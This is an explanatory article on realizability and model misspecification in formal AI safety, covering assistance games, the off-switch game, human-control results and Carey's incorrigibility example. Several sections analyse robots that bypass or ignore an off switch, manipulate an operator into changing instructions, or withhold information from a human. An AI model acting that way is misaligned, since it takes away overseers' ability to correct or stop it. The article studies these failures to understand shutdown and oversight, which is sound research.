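# Realizability and correct-model assumptions in formal work on AI safety

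## What it means for the truth to lie inside an agent's model

Realizability is the assumption that the process generating an agent's observations is among the hypotheses the agent can consider. The assumption is common in statistics, machine learning theory and game theory, and several well-known formal results in AI safety depend on some version of it, including proofs that a robot will let a person switch it off, methods for inferring what people want from what they do, and graphical methods for working out what an AI system has an incentive to do. Each of these results starts from a model that somebody wrote down and holds if that model is right.

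In this literature, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action given everything it has observed so far. A reward function assigns numbers to outcomes, and a good policy achieves a high total on average. A Bayesian agent does not know which world it is in, so it starts with a set of possible worlds, called its hypothesis class, and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight so that the weights sum to 1. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible observation. When an observation arrives, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 again. The new weights are the posterior. This procedure cannot add a hypothesis or raise a weight that starts at zero.

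For a Bayesian agent, realizability means that the true environment is in the hypothesis class and has positive prior probability. Misspecification is the failure of realizability, when no hypothesis in the class is true. Regret is the reward an agent loses through ignorance or error, compared with the best policy for the true environment.

Misspecified models are common. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, gives the example of Laplace's sunrise problem. Laplace treated each day's sunrise as an independent event with a fixed unknown probability, and so put the chance of another sunrise, after k sunrises in n days, at (k + 1)/(n + 2). Sunrises on different days are plainly not independent. Ryabko complains that researchers still choose models this way because a convenient model lets them prove fast convergence, even though the proof does not cover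 data from outside the model.

### Realizability is not identifiability

Suppose an agent wants to know a person's weight and sees only the readings of a bathroom scale that adds 2 kg. The agent's class includes a hypothesis for every possible weight, but in all of them the scale is accurate apart from random noise that averages out. The person weighs 70 kg, the readings average 72 kg, and the agent becomes certain that the weight is 72 kg. It predicts future readings as well as anybody could, but its class is still misspecified because no hypothesis in it combines a weight of 70 kg with an offset of 2 kg.

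If the model instead allows any offset, the truth is in the class and realizability holds. But the readings fit a weight of 70 with an offset of 2 exactly as well as 72 with 0 or 60 with 12. More readings never separate these hypotheses, so their relative odds stay where the prior put them. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data cannot single out the truth within the class. Adding hypotheses fixes misspecification but often makes identifiability worse. Here, identifying the truth requires a different kind of evidence, such as a reading for an object of known weight.

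### Grain of truth

Game theorists call realizability a "grain of truth." *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who begin an infinitely repeated game with beliefs about one another's strategies. Their beliefs contain a grain of truth if each player gives positive probability to the strategy the opponent actually follows. When this holds, the players come to predict future play accurately and eventually play a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone.

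This condition is harder to meet than its statistical counterpart. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that realizability may be an unrealistic assumption in statistics but is usually a consistent one, whereas in a game it may be inconsistent. Each player works out a best strategy from beliefs over some class of strategies, and that best strategy must belong to the class that the opponents have beliefs about. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) poses the problem in this form for any number of players. Only small classes were known to have this property until Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, constructed a large one. It contains every computable policy and the Bayes-optimal policies for a wide range of priors over the class. But they also found that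 when the environment is unknown, Bayes-optimal agents may fail to act optimally however long they play.

### The guarantee that needs no true hypothesis

One useful property of Bayesian prediction does not require realizability. It concerns log loss, which is −ln p for a forecaster who gave probability p to what then happened. The loss is 0 for a forecast of 1 that comes true and about 0.69 nats for a forecast of one half. The Bayesian agent's forecast is a mixture, the average of its hypotheses' forecasts weighted by the current posterior.

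Write π(h) for the prior weight of hypothesis h, and h(x₁…xₙ) for the probability that h gives to the whole sequence of observations. Multiplying the mixture's successive forecasts together gives the probability that the mixture assigned to the whole sequence at the outset:

ξ(x₁…xₙ) = Σ π(h) · h(x₁…xₙ), summed over all h in the class.

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

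ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ π(h) · h(x₁…xₙ).

Taking negative logarithms turns this into a statement about losses:

−ln ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≤ −ln h(x₁…xₙ) + ln(1/π(h)).

The left side is the agent's cumulative log loss, and −ln h(x₁…xₙ) is the cumulative log loss of predicting with h from the start. The agent's loss therefore never exceeds h's by more than ln(1/π(h)). If h has a prior probability of one in a million, the total gap is at most 13.8 nats, regardless of the number of observations.

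The derivation does not depend on where the data came from. In *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms*, Kakade and Ng prove a more general version and stress that it holds even if an adversary picks the data. They were motivated by the fact that, in practice, people choose models for tractability and often do not believe they are correct.

The bound is relative, so if every hypothesis in the class forecasts badly, the agent may too. The bound also requires a positive prior on h, but in a continuous class, such as all coin biases between 0 and 1, each hypothesis has prior probability zero. Kakade and Ng avoid this problem for common regression models by comparing the agent with a narrow spread of hypotheses around the best one, and the gap then grows with the logarithm of the number of observations. This approach can fail for larger classes. Ryabko shows that for some classes, some predictor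 keeps pace with the best member while every Bayesian mixture over the class falls behind at a steady rate. He concludes that it is better to choose a class large enough to contain the truth, even if prediction within it can never become perfect.

Realizability turns the relative bound into an absolute one. Let h be the true distribution μ. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* averages the inequality over the sequences that μ generates. This gives a bound on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), the average extra log loss from forecasting with q when outcomes follow p. The expected divergence between the true next-step probabilities and the agent's, summed over all time, is at most ln(1/π(μ)). Because the terms of this sum are non-negative and their total is finite, they must shrink towards zero, so the agent's forecasts converge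 to the true probabilities. With a prior of one in a million on the truth, the expected number of forecasts that are off by more than 0.1 is below 1,400. The data need not come from a stable source. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, counts other learning agents among the admissible environments. The result also doesn't require identifiability, because hypotheses that the data cannot separate make the same forecasts of those data.

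Hutter also bounds how much more an agent loses by acting on the mixture than it would if it knew μ. This excess grows only like the square root of the informed agent's loss. For this result, he assumes that actions do not influence what happens next.

### A coin whose true bias is missing

Suppose an agent betting on a coin allows only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 1/4 or that it is 3/4, and gives each a prior probability of one half. Each head triples the odds in favour of 3/4, and each tail divides them by three. The log-odds of 3/4 are therefore ln 3 (about 1.1) times the number of heads minus the number of tails.

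If the coin is fair, the log-odds take a random walk in steps of ln 3 with no drift. After 10,000 flips, the lead of heads over tails has a standard deviation of 100, and a lead of 100 means odds of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1. With probability 1, the walk also returns to zero infinitely often and goes arbitrarily far in both directions. The agent therefore alternates forever between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. Before the first flip, it correctly gave heads an even chance, and learning moved its forecast away from that.

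A posterior can concentrate on a false hypothesis even when the hypotheses are close to the truth. Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, gives the example of a fair coin and a model that allows only biases of 0.45 and 0.55. With enough data, the posterior puts almost all its probability on one of these values, with either value equally likely to be the one.

Suppose instead that the true chance of heads is 0.6. The log-odds now drift upwards by 0.2 × ln 3, or about 0.22, per flip. After 100 flips, heads lead by 20 on average, and a lead of 20 gives odds of 3.5 billion to 1 in favour of the hypothesis 3/4. Before each further flip, somebody offers the agent a ticket that costs 70 cents and pays a dollar on heads. The agent buys because it values the ticket at 75 cents, but the ticket is worth only 60. Refusing would lose nothing, so the agent's regret averages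 10 cents a flip, or 100 dollars over a thousand flips. Losing bets doesn't correct the agent's belief, because each tail lowers the odds a little, but heads are more common and raise them by more overall.

By the log-loss bound, the agent's total loss always stays within ln 2, about 0.69 nats, of the total loss of the hypothesis 3/4. But on this coin that hypothesis loses 0.727 nats per flip, while always forecasting one half loses 0.693. The agent therefore predicts nearly as well as the best hypothesis in its class, but worse than it did before it saw any data.

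### Closest in the class

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, found that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a particular set of hypotheses as data accumulate, even though none of them is true. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, state the result for independent observations and finitely many hypotheses, in which case the set contains the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to infinite-dimensional models and gave conditions that determine how fast the posterior concentrates. Fudenberg (2024) states in lecture slides that Berk's theorem requires exogenous data, which for an agent means that its own actions must not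 affect the data.

For the coin with bias 0.6, the divergence is 0.054 nats to the hypothesis 3/4 and 0.274 nats to 1/4, and the difference, 0.22, is the average drift in the log-odds toward 3/4 per toss. For the fair coin the two divergences are equal, and Berk had already shown by example that when several hypotheses tie for the smallest divergence, the posterior need not converge to any fixed distribution over them.

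The closest hypothesis need not be the best one to act on. An agent that believed the hypothesis 1/4, which is five times as far from the truth, would refuse the 70-cent ticket and lose nothing. KL divergence measures errors of probability on a logarithmic scale and does not depend on payoffs. Whether to buy the ticket depends only on whether the chance of heads is above 0.7, and the better predictor wrongly puts it above.

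Some of the damage comes from Bayes's rule, not only from the hypothesis class. Bervoets and colleagues study a conservative agent that moves only a fraction of the way from its old belief to the Bayesian posterior, with the fraction shrinking as observations accumulate (1/n is one admissible choice). They prove that its forecasts converge to the closest mixture of its hypotheses. In the coin example, it would end with weight 0.7 on 3/4 and 0.3 on 1/4, which gives a forecast of exactly 0.6, so it would turn the ticket down. Conservative updating helps only when a mixture is closer to the truth than any single hypothesis. If the true bias were 0.9, no mixture would be closer than 3/4, so the conservative agent would end there, like the Bayesian one.

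### Other losses under misspecification

Demski and Garrabrant list several things besides a settled posterior that an agent may lose when realizability fails. One is calibration, which means that events forecast at 75 per cent, for example, happen 75 per cent of the time. Events that the betting agent forecasts at 75 per cent happen 60 per cent of the time. *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) describes a less obvious failure. The data come in equal parts from two bell curves centred at −1 and +1, each with variance 1, so the overall variance is 2. The agent considers only single bell curves with variance 1. It correctly becomes certain that the mean is 0, but it remains certain that the variance is 1. It therefore expects values above 2 or below −2 about 5 per cent of the time, when they actually occur 16 per cent of the time.

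Estimates of hidden variables can be wrong even when every forecast is right, as the bathroom scale example showed. An agent can also be wrong about causal structure. Bervoets and colleagues describe an agent that assumes diet and sleep are independent causes of health when diet also affects sleep. Every hypothesis in its class makes diet and sleep uncorrelated, so a Bayesian learner never finds the correlation, however many people it observes.

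Demski and Garrabrant discuss AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which weights all computable environments by the length of the programs that produce them. AIXI's predictions satisfy the log-loss bound in any world, but the known optimality results for its actions all assume realizability. Whether it acts well without that assumption is an open question.

As the 2009 post concedes, a competent statistician would compare the fitted model's predictions with the data and see at once that they do not match. However, such checks are not part of Bayesian updating, so an agent needs a further rule for what to do when one fails. Nor would a check reveal any problem with the bathroom scale's readings.

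### Whose model has to be correct

Formal work on AI safety assumes a correct model of three things: a person's reward function, the way the person chooses, and the causal structure of the situation. In assistance games, a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. The robot's own model is a prior over reward functions, and the standard proofs assume that this prior includes the true one. If it doesn't, the robot can become confident in a different reward function and act on it, much as the betting agent acted on 3/4.

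In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers a person's hidden reward function from the person's behaviour. To do this, it needs a behavioural model, which is a rule for how the reward function produces the person's actions. One common choice, Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions exponentially more likely. The behavioural model is also part of the agent's own model because the agent uses it to update its beliefs, although a designer usually specifies it and gives the agent no way to revise it. If the rule does not allow for procrastination, an agent that sees someone put off a tax return may infer that the person does not mind the fine.

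The causal graph is usually the researcher's model of the situation. In a causal influence diagram, the researcher marks decision and utility nodes on the graph and reads off which variables the agent has an incentive to observe or control. The agent may represent the situation with a different graph, or with none. If the researcher leaves out an arrow, the agent's behaviour doesn't change, but the researcher can wrongly conclude, for instance, that the agent has no incentive to influence its overseer. Nothing the agent learns will correct the researcher's graph.

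## Assistance games and the proof that a robot will accept shutdown

The formal definition of an assistance game comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which calls its version a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game. The paper starts from a flaw in having a robot infer a person's reward function and then adopt it. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, but it should not want coffee itself. A CIRL game therefore fixes the robot's goal from the start as the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

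### The parts of the game

A CIRL game has two players, a human H and a robot R, and the following parts:

- a set S of world states;
- a set of actions for each player, Aᴴ and Aᴿ;
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that gives a definite number once the parameter θ is known;
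- a prior P₀ over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At every step both players see the state, choose actions, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The robot's policy takes only past states and actions as input, so the robot cannot work out θ from the rewards it receives.

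This definition assumes realizability. Because chance draws θ from P₀, some θ in Θ always describes the human's real reward function. The robot also starts with P₀ as its belief, so its prior is the distribution that the human's reward function came from. Outside the game, the prior and the reward function have different sources, since engineers write the prior while upbringing, culture and circumstance shape the person who uses the robot.

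### Why the robot needs only its belief

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the best pair of policies is easier to find in a CIRL game than in a general cooperative game with private information, because the only private information in a CIRL game is θ. In the general case, each player has to reason about what the other knows, and the known algorithms take doubly exponential time.

They use a construction that replaces the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that both players see and so does not see θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule δ, which lists an action for every possible θ. The human looks up the real θ in the rule and acts. The coordinator sees the action a and updates the belief b about θ:

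b′(θ) is proportional to b(θ) if δ(θ) = a, and is 0 otherwise.

The next state adds no evidence about θ, because the transition rule does not depend on θ. The coordinator therefore faces a single-agent problem with a hidden state, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of reward parameters. In any POMDP, the best next action depends on the past only through the current belief, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

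The update assumes that the belief starts at P₀, the real θ is in Θ, and the human follows δ. If the human departs from δ even once, the update can permanently set the weight of the real θ to zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They call the reduction's assumption that somebody can program both players with an agreed policy "clearly infeasible in reality", although they think the result may help in training people to be better teachers.

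### Paperclips and staples

In the worked example, the human moves once, and then the robot moves once. The human can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1, and p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The prior on θ is uniform.

Suppose the human's policy is to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if θ is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. The robot sees two staples and concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Because the robot will learn nothing more and the reward is linear in θ, it should act as if θ were 1/6. By that estimate, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes 90 staples.

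The inference depends on the robot knowing the human's policy. Much work on learning from demonstrations assumes an expert who takes the best immediate action, which here means making one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. If a human with θ = 0.49 acts as this expert would, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that assumes she is such an expert then infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own move is worth only 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so her total is about 4 higher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that expert demonstration need not be the best reply to a robot that assumes it. In the optimal pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, and the robot interprets her choice accordingly.

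In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, a robot that assumed expert behaviour did better when the simulated human chose demonstrations that would teach it well than when the human behaved as an expert. So a designer who assumes expert behaviour gives users a reason to behave differently.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies shutdown with a very small assistance game. The robot is considering one action, which has value U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and the human then either allows the action, for a payoff of U, or presses the switch, for a payoff of 0. Both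 players receive the same payoff.

The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better of its other two options. Theorem 1 assumes a rational human, who presses the switch exactly when U is negative.

To prove it, split U into its good part U⁺, which equals U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, and its bad part U⁻, which equals −U when U is negative and 0 otherwise. Then U = U⁺ − U⁻, and the robot's options have these expected values, with E for the average under the robot's belief:

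- acting: E[U⁺] − E[U⁻];
- switching off: 0;
- waiting: E[U⁺], because the human blocks every bad case and allows every good one.

Waiting beats acting by E[U⁻] and beats switching off by E[U⁺]. The incentive is the smaller of the two:

Δ = min(E[U⁺], E[U⁻]).

Neither quantity can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot assigns positive probability to both U > 0 and U < 0, then Δ is positive and waiting is strictly better than the alternatives.

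Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a rational human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so Δ is 4, the expected harm that the human would prevent. Even a robot that assigned probability 0.99 to +10 would wait, because acting would be worth 9.8 and waiting would be worth 9.9.

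The result depends on the button press being connected to the value of the action. If lightning has a 50% chance of disabling the robot while it waits, waiting is worth only half of the action's expected value of 2, so the robot does better to act. A human who presses the button when the action is bad gives the robot information, and the theorem is a version of the standard result that free information never hurts a single decision-maker.

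### Where the proof uses a correct model

Realizability enters when the robot lists the possible values of U. If its belief covers only positive values, then E[U⁻] is zero and the robot is indifferent between acting and waiting. Any small penalty for asking will then make it act, even if the real value is −10. The robot only needs to give some probability to the action being harmful, even if its hypothesis class leaves out the exact value of U, because the human decides whether the action goes ahead.

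Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume, "for now", that the robot's belief equals the prior from which U is drawn, so the robot's expected payoffs equal the payoffs people would get on average. If the human is rational, the robot's decision to wait does not depend on this assumption. A robot that thinks the action is good with probability 0.99 when the real figure is 0.6 underestimates Δ but still waits. Theorem 1 is therefore fairly robust to a wrong prior in this one-step game, where asking the human carries no penalty.

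The shutdown result is less robust to a wrong model of the human than to a wrong prior. The value of waiting is E[U⁺] only if the robot knows that the human presses the switch exactly when U is negative. Otherwise, the robot has to weigh the human's mistakes against its own, and the accuracy of its prior begins to matter.

### Certainty and human error

The corollary to Theorem 1 covers a robot that is certain the action has one value, u. The human lets the action go ahead with probability π(u). If u is positive, acting gives u and waiting gives π(u)u, so Δ = −u(1 − π(u)). If u is negative, switching off gives 0 and waiting gives π(u)u, so Δ = π(u)u. In both cases Δ is at most zero, and it equals zero only if the human makes no mistake. A robot certain of u therefore never strictly prefers to wait, and waiting is among its best options only if the human is rational. If the robot is certain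 of +10 and expects the human to press the switch wrongly 5 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 9.5 and acting is worth 10, so it acts.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a robot with precise knowledge of U already knows what it should do. But a robot can be certain about U and still be wrong. Suppose the real value is −10 and the human would press the switch 95 per cent of the time. The robot's calculation is the same as before, so it still bypasses the switch, even though this is when the human most needs it. The corollary does not distinguish this case from one in which the robot's belief is correct.

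Theorem 2 covers the case between these extremes, in which the robot is uncertain and the human sometimes errs. The human is noisily rational, a form of Boltzmann rationality, and allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

Here β sets the amount of noise. At β near 0 the human is rational, and at very large β she decides by something like a coin toss. The robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait is then

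Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

In the first term, σ² measures how unsure the robot is, and π′ is the slope of π, or how fast the human's chance of approving rises as the action gets better. The product is large when the robot has much to learn and the human's choice is informative. In the second term, C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess, by stopping an action the robot expects to be good or allowing one it expects to be bad. The term |μ|P(C) is the expected loss from such overrides if they were unrelated to U.

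The proof uses an identity for a normally distributed U with mean μ and variance σ², E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]. The left side is the value of waiting. If μ is positive, the robot's best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves −μ(1 − E[π(U)]) + σ²E[π′(U)], where 1 − E[π(U)] is the chance that the human stops the robot. If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0. The difference is then −|μ|E[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)], where E[π(U)] is the chance that the human overrides the robot by letting it act.

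With μ = 2, σ = 10 and β = 10, the first term is about 2.05 and the second about 0.92, so the robot's incentive to wait is about 1.1 and it waits. If σ falls to 3 while μ and β stay the same, the terms become about 0.22 and 0.90, so the incentive is negative and the robot acts.

The earlier two-value example shows the role of the prior. Suppose the robot believes that the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, and that the human judges correctly with probability q whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth 10(p + q − 1) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1), so the robot waits only if q is at least p, meaning that the human is at least as likely to be right as the robot's own first guess. If p = 0.6 and q = 0.73, the robot waits, and the human gets 3.3 on average instead of 2. If the robot's prior is wrongly set to 0.95 when the true probability is still 0.6, it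 expects 9 from acting and 6.8 from waiting, so it acts, and the human gets 2 on average. A wrong estimate of q can have the same effect. With the correct prior of 0.6, a robot that puts the human's accuracy at 0.55 will also act.

### How uncertain the designer should make the robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine the effects of making a robot less sure of itself in a version of the game where a designer sells the robot to unknown customers. The designer knows how customers' preferences are distributed, and the robot receives a noisy signal of what its own customer wants. In their plots, widening the robot's belief always strengthens its incentive to wait, but the value it produces peaks when the belief is as wide as the true Bayesian posterior. Widening the belief further reduces that value, and the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. They conclude that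 an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

"The Off-Switch Game" treats a correct posterior as the target and considers beliefs that are too wide or too narrow around it. It does not study a robot whose hypothesis class leaves out the truth, and it names model misspecification as a subject for future work. It also mentions the limitation that the human's button is the robot's only source of information about U. If other sources were available, a robot might disable the switch, learn about U from them, and then decide for itself.

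### An agent that already knows what the human values

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask when a CIRL agent will shut down in a wider class of problems. Their agent makes two decisions. Before the human decides whether to request shutdown, it can inform or mislead her, and afterwards it can comply or not. They call a policy shutdown aligned if the agent shuts down whenever shutdown is better for the human in expectation, given what she can observe. They prove that a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

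1. By the time of its second decision, the agent knows the human's values from its observations.
2. The agent's decision determines whether shutdown happens.
3. The human never requests shutdown when letting the agent continue would be better.
4. The agent knows everything that the human has observed.

Under these conditions, the agent can work out what the human would ask for. If she would certainly ask for shutdown, the third condition means that continuing cannot be better than shutting down, so an agent that maximises her utility shuts down. It does so because it already knows her values, whereas the robot in the off-switch game defers because the human knows something that it does not.

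The first and fourth conditions concern knowledge, and their proof computes the relevant probabilities from the same model that generates the situation. The agent therefore cannot be certain of values that the human does not have. Carey and Everitt say that the conditions hold only in restricted circumstances and cite Carey's earlier counterexamples, in which a CIRL agent with an inaccurate prior may ignore instructions.

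Shutdown alignment is also weaker than obedience. One of their examples is a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the opposite instruction and then does the opposite of what the user says. It shuts down exactly when it should, so it counts as shutdown aligned. Another of their theorems shows that shutdown alignment implies a weak form of obedience, but it requires the agent to be uncertain about the human's values. The CIRL result requires the agent to know those values, so the two results can almost never both apply.

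In a further example, a wrong model of the human leads the agent to do worse than if it had shut down. An operator wants one of three actions and reports which. If the agent manipulates the operator, the report changes predictably, according to one of two models. An agent that strongly favours one model will manipulate the operator and then decode the distorted report. Its expected utility is above 2/3 if that model is right but −2/3 if it is wrong, compared with 0 for shutting down. Leaving the operator alone and following the report gives 2/3 under both models. The CIRL agent rejects this safe policy because manipulation has a slightly higher expected utility under its prior.

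### When the human sees less than the robot

In the original game, the human knows everything that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption and find that a robot may bypass a perfectly rational human. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has code that suits only version 1.0 (legacy code) or only version 2.0 (modern code), and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

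| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the human on version 1.0 faces an average of −1 and stops it, while the human on version 2.0 faces an average of +2 and lets it run, so the overall value is 1. The robot can do better by running legacy code at once and waiting only with modern code, which raises the overall value to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal pair of policies.

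Nothing in this example is misspecified. Both players know the correct prior over states, which is part of the game. They also share one payoff, and asking the human does not reduce it. A correct model is therefore not enough for the off-switch result, which also requires a well-informed human. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the robot's observations add nothing useful to what the human already sees. When this condition fails, giving the human more information can make the robot wait less. In a variant with three operating system versions, the robot always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, but it runs one type of code without asking if she sees the whole number.

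The human can also learn from the robot's decision to wait. In the file example, she can infer from being asked that the code is modern, but only if she knows the robot's policy. Asymmetric information thus adds another assumption, that the human's model of the robot is correct. Garber and colleagues test how much their results depend on this assumption by studying a human who ignores what the robot's choice implies. Their main findings still hold, including that the robot may defer less when the human is better informed.

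Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, state exactly what is required on the human's side. They find that a robot that fully shares the human's goals would sometimes hide information from her. For example, a human might ask for a list of available versions of a software package when only the robot knows which ones will work on her machine. If the robot has no other way to tell her, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. She learns more from the shortened list than from the full one if she knows that the robot does this; otherwise she just sees fewer options, although in this example she still ends up with a version that works.

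Emmons and colleagues prove that the human can form calibrated beliefs about the world, even while the robot interferes with what she sees, if she knows the rules of the game and either knows the robot's policy or has a calibrated prior over its possible policies. Their game keeps the shared reward function and built-in prior of CIRL, so they assume that both the human and the robot have correct models.

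Some of the interference depends on how the human chooses. In one example from the paper, a human has to pick between two settings for a command. The better setting is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and the worse one is worth 0. A long manual page gives the exact values, and a short summary says only which setting is better. If the human is Boltzmann-rational with a temperature of 1, she gets about 3.93 on average after reading the summary and 3.86 after reading the manual, because she fairly often picks the worse setting when the manual shows a difference of only 1. A robot that maximises her reward will therefore show her only the summary. That is sensible if people really choose this way, but if the behavioural model is wrong, the robot withholds information for no benefit.

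*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) also gives each player private information, and it adds penalties for asking and for human oversight. Its two-state off-switch example shows why a robot should not ask every time. If the robot asks about good and bad proposals alike, the human learns nothing from the request, so she either approves them all or blocks them all. The calculation still weights every outcome by a single prior over both players' private information.

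### A prior that both players know

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) is the later variant closest to a working machine learning system, and the most explicit about its prior. The human sends the robot a set of choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The robot uses them to estimate her utility function and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. Its prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and the human's choices contain random noise. Both players know the prior and the amount of noise.

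They prove the earlier results again in this setting. A robot facing a rational human has no reason to avoid deferring. If the human makes errors, the robot will defer only if it is uncertain about her utility and expects to gain by deferring. Adding a cost for messages changes the first result, because a robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a rational human.

They also simulated 1,000 cases in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that ignored its uncertainty and kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred, while robots that kept some approximation of the full posterior sometimes did. The simulation did not test what happens when the robot's prior is of the wrong kind, because it drew each human's utility function from a Gaussian process, the same kind of model that the robot used to learn it.

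Benavoli and colleagues distinguish between being certain of the human's utility and knowing it, which the original corollary does not do. In their game, a robot with no uncertainty has perfect knowledge of the human's utility, which they explain is true only because the prior is common knowledge. They add that the robot would behave the same way if its certainty were mistaken, since its choice depends only on whether any uncertainty remains. In their conclusion, they write that a commonly known prior "is unlikely to hold in real-world applications", and they leave how much their results depend on it to later work.

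## Assistance games when the reward function is wrong

The robots in the proofs above are unsure of the reward parameter θ, but their formula for turning θ into a reward is always correct. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) studies a robot whose formula may contain a programming error and asks whether a human can still get good results by giving it instructions.

### A robot with a sign error

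In Carey's game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky action, worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. Before the robot chooses, the human recommends one of them.

The robot has the correct formula with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, its formula has a plus sign instead of a minus, so it values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The robot does not know that such an error is possible. It otherwise reasons well, with the right prior over θ and the assumption that the human recommends the best action except for a small chance, below 1 per cent, that she recommends one at random.

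A robot with the correct formula follows the recommendation. The faulty robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever θ is. It also learns nothing about θ from the recommendation. Under its formula, the human never has a reason to recommend the safe action, so the robot treats that recommendation as a random slip, which is equally likely under both values of θ.

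If θ is 0, the error does no harm, because the two formulas agree. If θ is 1, the risky action is really worth −50, and the robot's hypothesis class contains only 2 and 54. With the best possible recommendations, the game has this expected value:

| Robot's formula | θ | Probability | Reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
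| Faulty | 0 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Faulty | 1 | 0.05 | −50 | −2.50 |
| Total | | | | −1.05 |

No outcome is worth more than 2, so whatever the human does in the other 95 per cent of cases, she cannot make up for the 5 per cent chance of losing 50. She would do better to leave the robot in its box. This conclusion depends on Carey's numbers. If the chance of a sign error is q, the game is worth 1.5 − 25.5q, which is negative only when q is above about 6 per cent. But the faulty robot ignores instructions whatever the value of q.

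### Adding an off switch

Carey next puts a "button state" between the risky action and its result. In this state, the human can tell the robot to shut down, for a reward of 0. The faulty robot still carries on, because it compares 0 with 2 or 54. The off-switch theorem does not cover this robot, because the robot assigns zero probability to the action being harmful.

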